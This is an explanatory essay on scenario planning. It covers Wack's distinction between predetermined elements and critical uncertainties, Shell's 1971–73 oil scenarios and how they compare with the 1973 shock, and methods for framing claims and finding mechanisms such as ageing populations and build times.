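# Predetermined Elements and Critical Uncertainties in Scenario Building

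## What Pierre Wack meant by predetermined elements and critical uncertainties

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners write a small set of contrasting accounts, called scenarios, of how events could unfold, and managers check their decisions against each one. A scenario has to be coherent and plausible, but its writers do not claim that it will come true. According to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, the French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute that worked on defence) and the US military began to plan this way in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took the method into business in the 1970s.

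Anyone who writes a set of scenarios has to decide which features of the future will be the same in all of them and which will differ. Pierre Wack, a French economist who led Shell's scenario work for much of the 1970s, called the fixed features predetermined elements. Critical uncertainties are the open questions that matter to the decision. Later writers usually refer to Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

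### The definition and the Ganges example

Wack's predetermined elements are events "that have already occurred (or that almost certainly will occur)", while most of their effects are still to come. His example is a flood on the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, flooding will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares (now Varanasi) two days after that. Someone in Benares who hears of the rain can therefore foresee the flood about a week ahead by working out what the rain implies downstream.

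Wack's flood example works because the cause has already happened, the river carries the water to a known place, and the water takes a known time to get there. Wack forecast where and roughly when the flood would arrive, but not how high the water would be. A flood's arrival can be predetermined while its size remains uncertain, so a planner who calls something predetermined has to say exactly which aspects of it are.

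The words in brackets make the definition much wider. Anyone can check whether rain has fallen, but the claim that an event "almost certainly will occur" is a forecast, and it is only as good as the planner's judgement. Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, quote a version without the bracketed words and attribute predetermined elements to "underlying systemic structures". Wack needed the wider version, because by 1973 he and his colleagues were treating an oil supply disruption that had not yet begun as predetermined.

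Wack defined predetermined elements but gave no matching definition of critical uncertainties. He wrote that planners should clarify these uncertainties as much as the predetermined elements, since people who face uncertain situations "have a right to know just how uncertain they are". In practice, a critical uncertainty is an open question whose answer would change the decision at hand.

### Why one forecast is seldom enough

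Wack argued that, strictly speaking, a planner can forecast the future only when all of its elements are predetermined. If one element is open and has two possible outcomes, there are two possible futures. Each additional independent element of that kind doubles the number, so ten give 1,024, and a single forecast picks only one of them. Wack thought that some elements of the future are always predetermined, but seldom enough to justify a single forecast.

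Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Most forecasters assume that tomorrow will be much like today, and much of the time it is, but the assumption fails at turning points, when managers most need warning. In one of his examples, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters in the summer of 1981 was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

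A forecast can give several outcomes with a probability for each instead of predicting just one. Kees van der Heijden, who took over Shell's scenario team in 1988, rejected this approach in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*. He held that a probability has meaning only where there is a record of similar events, as with the weather, or where it follows from laws of nature, as with dice. Strategy mostly concerns events without precedent, and he called an expert's probability for such an event "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless".

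This argument also causes trouble for his own side, because to call something predetermined is to judge that its probability is close to one. The Ganges flood passes van der Heijden's test because the river has risen after heavy rain many times before, but one government's conduct in a particular year does not. His defenders can fairly answer that the planner relies on an account of causes and never needs a number. But someone still has to judge whether that account is strong enough to exclude the alternatives.

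### The exercise at Shell Française

Wack arrived at the distinction through an exercise that disappointed him. In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a system that looked six years ahead. The company soon decided that this was too short, because oil projects have long lead times, and asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to try looking 15 years ahead. Wack was then at Shell Française, the group's French company. He and his colleagues knew the scenarios of Herman Kahn, an American defence analyst who had started by describing ways hostile nations could use nuclear weapons, and wanted to see whether a company could use the technique.

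The planners saw two large uncertainties in France. The first was the supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil. Producers had recently begun to develop gas in France and the Netherlands. The second was whether France would keep the rules that favoured national oil companies and held down Shell's market share. As a member of the European Community, it might at some point have to liberalise them. The planners combined large or small gas supplies with liberalised or unchanged rules to make four scenarios.

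They found that it would almost quadruple their work to describe each one in as much detail as a normal plan. The more serious problem was that the scenarios did not help anyone decide. Wack wrote that the exercise led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". He did not list these, but one might be to hold back on oil investment because gas is plentiful, and another to go after customers because the market is liberalised. A manager who receives all four scenarios has incompatible advice and no grounds for choosing between them.

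Studying the uncertainties rescued the exercise. Wack recalled that as the planners worked out how the uncertainties affected one another, they learned "what was certain and inevitable and what was not". He gave no French example. He made the point more firmly about scenarios that Shell's central planners drew up in 1971, saying that some things that looked uncertain might be predetermined because many of the outcomes were not possible.

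As an invented example, suppose that large gas supplies could reach France only under liberalised rules. Large supplies could not then be combined with unchanged rules, so three scenarios remain. If the planners also learn that large supplies are certain to arrive, liberalisation is certain too. According to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons, who worked from Wack's personal papers, planners uncover the true uncertainties by identifying the predetermined elements. Without this step, a list of open questions is likely to be too long.

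Wack called scenarios of the French kind "first-generation" scenarios. They merely put numbers on alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties, for example an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. When Shell's top managers saw the 1971 set, they could not use it to make strategic decisions. Wack did not think they feared uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what a well would contain. In exploration, though, they had geological theory and comparisons with similar rock structures to guide them, whereas the scenarios presented uncertainties without any basis for judging them.

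Wack still regarded first-generation scenarios as a necessary stage. Their purpose is understanding, which includes finding out what is predetermined, and he thought it almost impossible to go straight to what he called decision scenarios. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) quotes him as saying that these describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". All of this is Wack's own account, published some fifteen years after the French exercise, when he was recommending his method. It is good evidence of what he thought the lesson was, but weaker evidence of how quickly he and his colleagues learned it.

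### How much of the idea was Wack's

Writers on planning usually credit the distinction to Wack, who gave it the definition that others quote and argued in print that it is fundamental to planning. Scenario work at Shell began before he joined it. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, trace it to 1965, when Jimmy Davidson, head of economics and planning in the exploration and production division, had the company veteran Ted Newland start thinking about the long term. Newland and Henk Alkema prepared Shell's first oil-price scenarios, which reached senior executives by mid-1971. Around that time Davidson brought in Wack, chiefly to get those executives' attention. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work.

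Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, also describes a team. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he lists the terms that were new to him when he arrived, including "pre-determined elements", which colleagues used for factors already "in the pipeline". This shows that the term was in common use at Shell more than a decade before Wack's article, but not who coined it. Wack had been on the team since 1971 and could have brought the term with him. Jefferson was writing nearly fifty years later, and he warns that his memories differ from those of some others involved.

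Credit tends to go to the best-known name. *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, says Wack named the turbulent years ahead "the rapids". Jefferson attributes the term to another colleague, Gareth Price.

The distinction between predetermined elements and uncertainties may be older than Shell's scenarios. getAbstract, a publisher of book summaries, reports in its digest of van der Heijden's book on scenarios that Shell's planners took it from Kahn. According to the digest, Kahn held that the "predetermineds" play out the same way in every scenario, while the uncertainties play out differently. The digest is only a summary of van der Heijden's account of Kahn's view, so it cannot settle the question, but it fits the rest of the record, since Wack and Newland both sought Kahn out.

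### How the idea spread

Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, described the techniques Shell had developed in *The Art of the Long View*, first published in 1991 and later in paperback (Schwartz, 1996). According to a reader's summary, Japan in Canada's *The Art of the Long View by Peter Schwartz*, he built scenarios from driving forces (the factors that push the outcome a planner cares about), predetermined elements and critical uncertainties. His predetermined elements include slow-moving factors such as demography. A certain number of people are sure to reach a certain age by a certain date because they have already been born, which corresponds to the rain that has already fallen in Wack's metaphor.

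The procedure that consultants took from Schwartz focuses mostly on the uncertainties. They choose the questions that are both most important and most uncertain, usually two, and use them as axes to make a grid of four scenarios. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of techniques, credits Wack with this grid. Wilkinson and Kupers disagree. They say such grids were never central at Shell, and that people associate them with the company because Schwartz promoted them afterwards. Wack's own article supports their account, since he presents the grid there as an exercise that did not help anyone make decisions.

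Schwartz's grid is still an improvement on the French one, because its users have to ask which uncertainties matter before they combine any. But it does not require them to study the uncertainties to find any that are actually predetermined. *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide by FoAM, a group that uses the method, describes the resulting scenarios as evocative but "not too surprising", a complaint Wack would have recognised. Burt and Wright find that people who study uncertainty in business have paid "scant attention" to predetermined elements.

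Van der Heijden kept closer to the predetermined half of the idea. He wrote in his paper on strategy that scenario thinkers concentrate on what is "predictable to a degree", so that they never have to say of a bad outcome, "We could have known." He named inertia as the most important source of predictability after the laws of nature, and added that its effect wears off with time. Wack sorted elements into kinds, whereas van der Heijden treated predictability as a matter of degree that declines as the planner looks further ahead.

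### Sorting a list four ways

Wack's two terms do not cover everything on a planner's list. An event that "almost certainly will occur" may depend on a condition that nobody has written down, and many open questions have no bearing on the decision. The table adds two labels for these cases and applies all four to an invented official in Benares who hears of heavy rain upstream and must decide whether to evacuate a riverside quarter.

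| Label | Test | The official's list | Treatment in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predetermined | The event has occurred, or almost certainly will, and its consequences are still to come | The river will rise within about a week | The same in every scenario |
| Conditional | The outcome is predetermined only if a stated condition holds | The riverside road will flood, provided that engineers upstream keep the barrage gates open | The same wherever the condition holds; the condition itself needs sorting |
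| Critically uncertain | The answer is open and would change the decision | Will the water top the embankment? | Differs between scenarios |
| Open but unimportant | The answer is open and would not change the decision | Will the river peak in the morning or at night, if people must leave the day before? | Left out, or set at any convenient value |

The labels "predetermined" and "critical uncertainty" hold only for a particular decision and planning horizon, which is how far ahead the scenarios look (here, days). A ferry operator in the same city may care a great deal about the hour the flood peaks. An engineer choosing the height of an embankment meant to last fifty years learns very little from this week's rain.

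## How Shell sorted the oil market before the 1973 price shock

Shell's four scenarios of 1971 gave its managers open questions but no way to judge them. Over the next two years, Wack and his colleagues re-examined the oil market for outcomes that seemed uncertain but were in fact predetermined. They concluded that a major disruption of the oil supply was already on its way.

At that time Western companies still ran much of the Middle East's oil production under concessions and paid the host governments tax on each barrel. Many of the big exporting countries belonged to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). In 1971 the companies and the Gulf governments had agreed terms at Tehran, which they were to renegotiate in 1975. In all four of the 1971 scenarios, the governments took more money per barrel after 1975. The planners now asked whether the same governments would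 also want to sell less oil.

### Rising demand for imports

Shell's earlier long-range studies had found that the world would soon have almost no spare capacity to produce crude oil, and that the Arabian Gulf would have to supply whatever other regions could not. A few Gulf states would therefore have to meet most of any growth in imports. According to Wack, the consuming countries' imports had grown for many years by about one million barrels a day each year, and later by about two million. Most of the industry accepted forecasts that imports would grow much faster from the mid-1970s.

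In the United States, domestic oil output had peaked. Natural gas had been meeting the growth in energy demand, but regulators held its price down, and gas production stopped growing in 1972. Coal companies were not developing new resources because forecasters expected nuclear power to take the market, but too few nuclear plants were working. US demand was so large that growth of even 3% or 4% a year required much more imported oil. In Japan, the economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and oil demand by about 20%, a rate that doubles demand in less than four years.

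Some of these conditions were predetermined. American oil production had already peaked, and nobody could build a fleet of nuclear plants by 1975. Japan's growth was less certain because a recession could interrupt it. The planners knew this, and one of the earlier studies had found that only something close to a sustained worldwide depression would slow demand enough to prevent a sellers' market. They took the demand figures that their managers already accepted and asked whether anyone would supply that much oil, so they did not need to believe the forecast themselves.

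### Why the producers would hold back

A country's reserve-to-production ratio is its known reserves divided by its yearly output, which gives the number of years the oil would last at that rate. In *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, a collection edited by Bösch and Graf (2014), the historian Nuno Luis Madureira shows how much the ratio could matter to a government. In February 1972 two members of Kuwait's parliament claimed that the country had 24 billion barrels left, not the 66 billion that the oil company reported. Kuwait then limited output to 2 million barrels a day, a rate at which 66 billion barrels would last about 90 years and 24 billion about 33. A later official estimate supported the higher figure, but the limit was already in place.

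Shell's planners worked out Iran's ratio of reserves to production under each of the 1971 scenarios. They expected the industry to find more oil in Iran than it pumped for the first five years, and less for the next five. The ratio dropped quickly in all four scenarios because output grew so fast, which made its fall a candidate for a predetermined element. The planners inferred that Iran would stop trying to expand production and try to raise prices instead, perhaps cutting output as well. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. The falling ratio followed from arithmetic once the planners accepted the demand forecast, but Iran's change of policy was their judgement about what a government would do.

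The oil companies planned for Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Except in the low-growth scenario, this would earn the government more than it could usefully spend. The government could bank the surplus, which would lose value to inflation and devaluation, or leave the oil in the ground. The oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, said in early 1972 that leaving it in the ground would be by far the more profitable choice.

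The planners then arranged the main exporters by their reserves and by their "absorptive capacity", meaning their ability to spend oil revenue productively.

| | Limited reserves | Ample reserves |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited capacity to spend** | Libya, Qatar | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi |
| **Ample capacity to spend** | Algeria, Venezuela, Indonesia | None, in Wack's judgement |

A country can keep raising output for decades only if it has both enough oil and a use for the income. Saudi Arabia had the oil but no use for the extra income. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for funds, but not enough oil. Wack thought that if Indonesia had owned the Saudi reserves, the growth everyone was forecasting might have happened.

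The hard cases are Iran, Iraq and Nigeria, which Wack listed as a separate group. For Iran he relied on the falling ratio. He gave no numerical threshold for "ample", so readers cannot check how close any of the three came to the empty cell.

Some producers were already behaving as the planners expected. Libya cut its output from 3.7 to 2.9 million barrels a day within five months in 1970, after Venezuelan experts advised slower pumping to protect the fields' gas pressure. Madureira finds that most Western governments and companies missed what was happening. The Americans saw the Libyan cuts mainly as a bargaining tactic, and observers attributed Kuwait's output limit to uncertainty about its reserves. But Saudi Arabia, the country that mattered most, raised its output from 3.2 million barrels a day in January 1970 to 8.3 million in September 1973. By the spring of 1973, falling pressure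 in the Saudi fields had led the government to warn the operating company to cut back. Shell's planners had made their judgement in 1972, when Saudi restraint was still a prediction.

### The six scenarios of 1972

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. The three scenarios in the A family all began with the predetermined element, a disruption of the oil supply timed for the Tehran renegotiation in 1975. They differed in the uncertain element, how the consuming countries dealt with the shortage. In A1 private companies solved the problem, in A2 governments stepped in, and in A3 nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed.

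In the B scenarios, there was somehow enough energy. Many managers already believed this, since the company was used to finding more oil, ordering more tankers and expanding its markets. The planners wrote these scenarios to show the managers what they would have to believe for that to happen.

Scenario B1 required about ten years of low economic growth to keep oil demand within the available supply. This had seemed possible in the downturn of 1971, but by 1972 a boom was starting, and the planners doubted that governments would tolerate the unemployment that low growth would cause. Scenario B2, which Wack called "a totally artificial construct", assumed that everyone would behave well, with producers compromising and consumers immediately cutting back their use of oil.

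B3 kept both high growth and plentiful oil. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario, because three extremely unlikely things had to happen together:

- **Finding and producing the oil.** Demand in 1985 would require 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.
- **Willing producers.** Countries that could not spend the revenue would have to pump the oil anyway and bank the money.
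- **No accidents.** With no spare capacity left, there could be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

The Saudi figure alone was almost three times what the country produced in September 1973.

### What multiplying the 30% chances assumes

Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the reserves needed for 1985 in each oil province taken individually. They thought the chance of finding them in every province at once was very small. Wack reported neither the number of provinces nor the combined chance, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. With three provinces, the chance of success in all of them is

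0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or just under 3%.

With five provinces it is about a quarter of 1%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the provinces are independent, so that success in one doesn't change the chances of success in the others. That is reasonable for the geology, since the rocks under Alaska have no effect on the rocks under Nigeria. But drillers in both places use the same techniques and respond to the same oil price, so a better survey method, or a price high enough to pay for more wells, would raise the chances everywhere.

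If success in one province raised the chance of success in a second to 60%, and success in both raised the chance in a third to 80%, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. If a single shared cause decided all three outcomes, it would be 30%. Whether the combined chance is "very small" therefore depends on how much the provinces have in common, and the 30% estimates alone don't justify Wack's description of the required output as "clearly an impossibility".

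The calculation also counts anything less than complete success as failure. If the three provinces are independent, there is about a 22% chance that two or more succeed, which might leave only a modest shortage, and about a 34% chance that none does, which would leave a severe one. The 30% figures therefore make a shortfall very likely but don't determine its size.

The argument about willing producers was stronger because it held even if geologists found all the oil. Governments that did not want the money would still have had little reason to pump it at the rate consumers needed.

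### The phantom scenarios of 1973

Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. It also warned the governments of the large consuming countries. In 1973 the planners dropped all the B scenarios. Booming economies had ruled out B1, and B3 still depended on miracles. They dropped B2 because talks with governments had persuaded them that governments would react only after the event.

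The disruption now became the "surprise-free" scenario. Wack wrote that the planners did not know how soon it would come, how high prices would go or how the various players would react, "but we knew it would happen". They saw only two ways to delay it and ruled out both. One was a discovery as large as the Middle East's reserves, in a region that could easily spend the income. The other was for consuming countries to seize the producers by force.

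Shell's executives were still reluctant to stop building refineries and tankers while the company was booming, so the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions. In one the disruption came 5 years late, and in the other 15 years late. The planners used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not come.

They took the two delays from the life of an oil facility, which typically took five years to bring into service and 15 to pay for itself. Suppose Shell cancelled a refinery in 1973. If the shock came five years late, the refinery would have opened just in time for the slump, so Shell would have lost little by cancelling it. If the shock came 15 years late, the refinery would have recovered its cost first, and Shell would have given up a sound investment. Wack did not publish any of the regret figures.

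Delaying the disruption by 5 years changes only its date, but for a refinery ordered in 1973, a 15-year delay is close to no disruption at all. So although the planners called the disruption certain, managers considering the 15-year phantom scenario had to work out what it would cost if the planners were wrong.

The planners handled the remaining uncertainties separately. They ran three simulations, with the shock arriving before, during or after a cyclical downturn in the economy. They described two pure types of government reaction, one that relied on market forces and one that intervened, which Wack called *dirigiste*. They expected every country to mix the two, with West Germany closer to the market and France closer to intervention.

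### What the planners got right

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces. After the United States began to resupply Israel, Arab oil ministers met in Kuwait on 16 and 17 October. They raised the price without the companies' agreement, cut production and embargoed countries they regarded as hostile. The price of oil rose about fourfold.

| Question | Shell's planners before October 1973 | What happened |
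|---|---|---|
| Would there be a disruption? | Yes | Yes |
| When? | Left open; the 1972 scenarios used 1975 | October 1973 |
| How high would the price go? | Left open; $6.15 a barrel in the highest scenario of January 1973 | Roughly $10 |
| What would set it off? | Left open; producers' interests, or an accident | Production cuts during a war |
| Could producers place their surplus revenue? | Many at Shell expected serious problems | No serious problems, in Jefferson's account |

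The planners were right that a disruption would come and did not claim to know the date. Their biggest error was on price. Jefferson found that Shell, in a paper of January 1971, could not foresee oil above $2.75 a barrel in 1975. The highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Madureira similarly reports that Shell expected the price of Gulf crude to double to $5 by 1975 and reach $7 or $8 by 1985. That implies a starting price of about $2.50, so a fourfold rise takes it to about $10. The actual price was outside the range the planners had presented as the possible extremes.

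The planners correctly treated the price as uncertain, but the range they considered was too narrow. A company that had tested its plans against $6.15 would still have been unprepared for a price more than 50 percent higher.

Some people connected with Shell considered higher prices. Jefferson recalls telling Sir David Barran, chairman of Shell Transport and Trading, to expect $10 to $12 a barrel. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull 2022) describes a British government report of May 1973 that drew on Shell's scenarios and had a worst case of $9. Victor Rothschild, who headed the unit that wrote the report and had been Shell's research director, told ministers that prices might quadruple. So people were discussing prices of the right order of magnitude before the war, though Shell's January scenario book did not include them.

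The planners had argued that the Saudis would hold back oil because they could not use the money. After 1973, however, exporters with large surpluses recycled them into the world economy without the trouble that many of Jefferson's colleagues expected. The argument that oil in the ground held its value better than cash may still hold, but a limited capacity to spend at home seems to have been a weaker restraint than the table implied, so the planners may have been right about the cuts partly for the wrong reason.

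### Did the war cause the shock?

If the disruption was predetermined, it should have come without the war. Historians and economists disagree about this, and Madureira sets out three positions.

Some writers attribute the price shock mainly to political and military decisions. Egypt prepared for war in great secrecy between April and October 1972, and Saudi Arabia helped pay for it. No study of reserves and revenues could have revealed this. On this view, Shell expected a disruption, but a different one happened.

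Many economists argue that the market was already out of balance. Demand had boomed while long-term agreements held the price down, so the price would have jumped once those agreements broke. They point out that the prices of other industrial commodities rose by similar amounts at the time without an embargo. An Arab embargo in 1967, when there was spare capacity, had also failed.

Others stress that control of the oil shifted from companies to governments. Once governments owned the reserves, they had reason to make them last, and in October 1973 they cut output as well as refusing to sell to certain buyers. The cuts mattered more than the embargo, which buyers avoided by switching suppliers.

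Shell's case fits the second and third positions well. Wack also had an answer to the first, because he treated wars and other accidents as normal in the oil business. He compared them with typhoons in the Philippines, where a storm is sure to test a strong roof and only the timing is uncertain. With no spare capacity, some accident would eventually cause a shortage. That is a good argument for expecting a disruption at some time in the 1970s, but a much weaker one for expecting prices to rise fourfold in a few months. The war probably made a large difference to that rise, though this can't be tested.

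Turnbull notes that BP and other companies, like Shell, warned governments of trouble. James Akins, who directed fuels and energy at the US State Department, reached much the same conclusion by a different method. But many well-informed people disagreed. The economist Morris Adelman predicted a long-term fall in the oil price, and Britain's Department of Trade and Industry was still forecasting lower prices in 1973.

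### How far to trust the story

Most of the familiar account comes from Wack's 1985 article, written twelve years after the shock. The surviving documents support its main points but do not justify all of its confidence. In May 1973 the planners issued a 38-page report built on a single scenario of a tightening oil market. Jefferson quotes its writers as admitting that this was "an extreme assumption". They may have meant the severity of the scenario rather than the disruption itself, but the phrase fits poorly with "we knew it would happen".

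The date of "the rapids" is also uncertain. Wack presented it as part of the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson traces the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the shock. Turnbull describes a branching river in Wack's presentation of September 1972, but the drawing he prints comes from the 1974 book.

The historian Jenny Andersson, who worked in Wack's archive, has a broader objection. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) she argues that Wack and later Schwartz turned the scenarios into a myth of foresight, and that Shell used them mainly to influence people. OPEC was claiming that oil was a limited resource whose price should reflect its scarcity, and in 1972 the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the planet's future, published a report on the limits to growth. In Andersson's view, Shell wanted its managers and Western governments to imagine a future in which big oil companies still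 had a leading role.

Turnbull found similar evidence in British government files. When Barran warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, in the autumn of 1971, he hoped among other things to discourage further nationalisation. This gave Shell a reason to describe the disruption as inevitable, so the independent evidence from Libya and Kuwait is stronger than Shell's own assurances. But this motive does not make the forecast wrong. Andersson herself reports that Shell's planners had understood since their first exercise in 1967 that political decisions might control how much oil was produced.

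It is also unclear how much the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack estimated that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios and preparing for the A family. This shocked him, and he designed the 1973 set to change how managers saw the world. He believed it succeeded, though he added that the events of October convinced anyone who still had doubts.

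According to Turnbull, the historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's strategy. Turnbull disagrees, citing Wack's papers. Jimmy Davidson also recalled that the early work of Newland and his colleagues led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. One of these investments was a half share in the reactor business Gulf General Atomics, which Shell bought in 1973. Shell gave up the share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the company's reactor profitably at realistic prices.

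## Stating a claim and finding what fixes its outcome in advance

Shell's planners were certain of a disruption to the oil supply, but "disruption" could mean anything from a few weeks' shortage to a fourfold rise in price. Before planners can classify a driving force as predetermined or uncertain, they have to restate it as a specific claim, with a quantity, a threshold, a date and the assumed conditions. Then they look for a mechanism that fixes the outcome by leaving no time or no means for anything else to happen.

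### Writing the claim

"The population is ageing" is a typical driving force. Planners cannot classify it as predetermined or uncertain, because it covers some numbers that are already settled and others that depend on choices people have not yet made. Planners in an invented country of 10 million people, looking 15 years ahead from the start of 2026, could rewrite it as the following claims.

| Claim about the start of 2041 | What decides it | Result |
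|---|---|---|
| At least 7.8 million residents will be aged 20 or over, provided that no more than 200,000 adults leave on balance | Deaths among people who are alive now | Settled, under the stated condition |
| At least 400,000 children will be under 5 | Births from 2036 to 2040 | Open |
| At least 300,000 more people will have moved in than moved out | Wages, wars and immigration law, at home and abroad | Open |
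| At least 23% of residents will be 65 or over | Mostly deaths; births affect only the total | Close to settled |

Everyone who will be 20 or over in 2041 is at least 5 years old now. The planners could have set the limit at 15, since those people are alive too, but official estimates take longest to reflect the newest births. The claim about young children can be divided further. Most of the women who will have those children are already alive, so the number of possible mothers is nearly settled, but the number of children each will have is open.

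The claim about the share of older people depends on both settled and open numbers. Suppose the country will have 2.4 million people aged 65 or over and 6.1 million aged 15 to 64. If there are 1.2 million children, older people make up 24.7% of the population. If there are 1.8 million children, 50% more, the share falls only to 23.3%. The number of births makes little difference to a pensions ministry planning over this horizon, though it affects how many schools the country needs.

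The threshold in a claim should come from the decision it informs. If a health ministry would build more care homes only if it expected over 500,000 people aged 80 or more, the claim should use 500,000. The date should be when the decision takes effect, which for a care home is some years after the ministry orders it. The conditions list what the planners are not trying to forecast, and somebody must be able to check them, because a condition like "provided that nothing unexpected happens" would make almost any claim true.

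### Three lists of mechanisms

Once the planners have a claim, they try to complete the sentence "this cannot turn out otherwise by that date because…". If they can only point to a trend that has lasted for years, with no known mechanism behind it, they have a much weaker reason to trust the claim than if they could name a cause that fixes the outcome.

Several writers have listed places to look for predetermined elements. Peter Schwartz names slow-changing phenomena, constrained situations, developments already in the pipeline, and "inevitable collisions", in which two trends or commitments cannot both survive. Charles Roxburgh, in McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, lists demographic trends, economic action and reaction, the reversal of unsustainable trends, and scheduled events. Selin (2025) offers five "lenses" in *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns* (MIT Sloan Management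 Review). The table roughly matches these lists to the mechanisms discussed below.

| What fixes the outcome | Schwartz | McKinsey | Selin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock that ages | Slow-changing phenomena; in the pipeline | Demographic trends | Temporal and path-dependent |
| A project under way | In the pipeline | – | Temporal and path-dependent |
| A physical or financial limit | Constrained situations | Economic action and reaction | Material and physical |
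| A trend that cannot continue | Inevitable collisions | Reversal of unsustainable trends | – |
| A scheduled event | In the pipeline | Scheduled events | Temporal and path-dependent |
| An actor with few options | Constrained situations | – | Political and economic |
| Institutions, expert opinion or custom | – | – | Political and economic; knowledge-driven; cultural |

The lists also differ in their degree of certainty. Roxburgh writes of "inevitable or near-inevitable" futures, while Selin warns that some of her certainties may be less fixed than people assume.

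### Stocks that age

A stock here is a group of things that already exist and disappear slowly, such as people, houses or lorries. Planners can work out its future size from its present size if every future member already exists and they know how fast members leave.

Population forecasts are a good test because the United Nations has published them since the 1950s. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared old projections with later estimates. For people aged roughly 15 to 64, errors for major world regions stayed within 2%. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America combined, the UN overestimated the number of children under 5 by 12% and underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12%.

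The age above which errors were small also rose with the horizon, from about 20 in a 20-year projection to about 25 in a 25-year one. The forecasts were unreliable for people who had not yet been born when the forecasters made them. This pattern is better evidence for the mechanism than accuracy alone, since a forecaster can be accurate by luck.

*SCOPE 2021*, a scorecard on osteoporosis in Europe, treats the UN's 15-year projections as relatively robust for people who will be 50 or older in 2034, because all of them were already adults in 2019. Projections for the very old are less robust because they depend on death rates, and forecasters have usually underestimated how fast life expectancy would rise.

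The direction of the threshold therefore matters. Suppose a 15-year projection gives 500,000 people aged 80 or over and is 12% too low, as the European and North American ones were on average. The true number will be about 568,000, so "at least 450,000" looks safe, while "no more than 550,000" would be false. Single forecasts can be further off than the average. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, noted that 15-year forecasts for industrialised countries were often 15% or more too low for women aged 85 and over, and up to 30% too high for children under 5. He thought such forecasts gave useful information for perhaps 10 to 15 years.

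A stock can also be wrong at the start. Nigeria's 1991 census found 88 million people where statisticians had expected 123 million. Such errors persist as a group ages, because forecasters calculate its later size from its starting size. Keilman found that a UN projection for Central America overestimated the number of people aged 35 to 39 in 1950 by 5%. The same error appeared among people aged 40 to 44 in 1955 and moved up the age range every five years. Keilman subtracted each group's starting error from its later ones to separate bad counting from bad assumptions.

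Migration is the biggest risk to claims about a single country's adult population. According to the National Research Council, past projections got the direction of net migration right in only 60% of cases, little better than chance. Migration explained at least as much of the error in country projections as fertility did. In most countries the flows were too small to matter much, but in some small countries they were enormous. The UN did not use a probabilistic model for net migration until the 2024 edition of its projections, according to its *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024).

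A claim about the number of adults in American Samoa, a small Pacific territory, needed to be conditional on emigration, which was higher than projected. *A Synthetic Population for Modelling the Dynamics of Infectious Disease Transmission* compared an official projection for 2010 with that year's census. The projection put 68% of residents between the ages of 15 and 64, but the census figure was 61%. Between 2006 and 2010, net emigration exceeded the projection by 4,413 people, and there were also more births and deaths than expected.

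Population projections tend to be less accurate for smaller countries and longer periods. The average error for individual countries was 4.8% in 5-year projections and 17% in 30-year projections. In 20-year projections, it was 19% for countries with fewer than a million people but only 4% for those with 100 million or more. World projections were more accurate still, with an average error of 2.8% in the UN's projections for the year 2000, because country errors partly cancel out and migration between countries doesn't change the world total. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most world projections were within 1% or 2% of later estimates.

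A population projection can be close on the total but further off on births. China's birth rate in 2025 was 5.6 per 1,000 people, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The UN had projected 6.2 only a year earlier, which was about 10% too high. The population of 1.40 billion was 9.6 million, or less than 1%, below the projection. Over a long enough horizon, though, births determine the total. The UN projected 11.21 billion people for 2100 in its 2015 edition and 10.18 billion in its 2024 edition. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a study in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick stress this cut. They expect the world's population to peak around 2056, almost three decades earlier than the UN does.

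### Projects under way

A refinery, power station or data centre takes years to build, so planners who know the minimum build time know that none can open sooner unless work has already started. Shell's planners used this reasoning to rule out a fleet of nuclear plants by 1975. Build times can therefore set an upper limit on what will open by a given date. For example, if only 12 power stations are under construction and a new one takes at least six years to build, at most 12 will open within five years.

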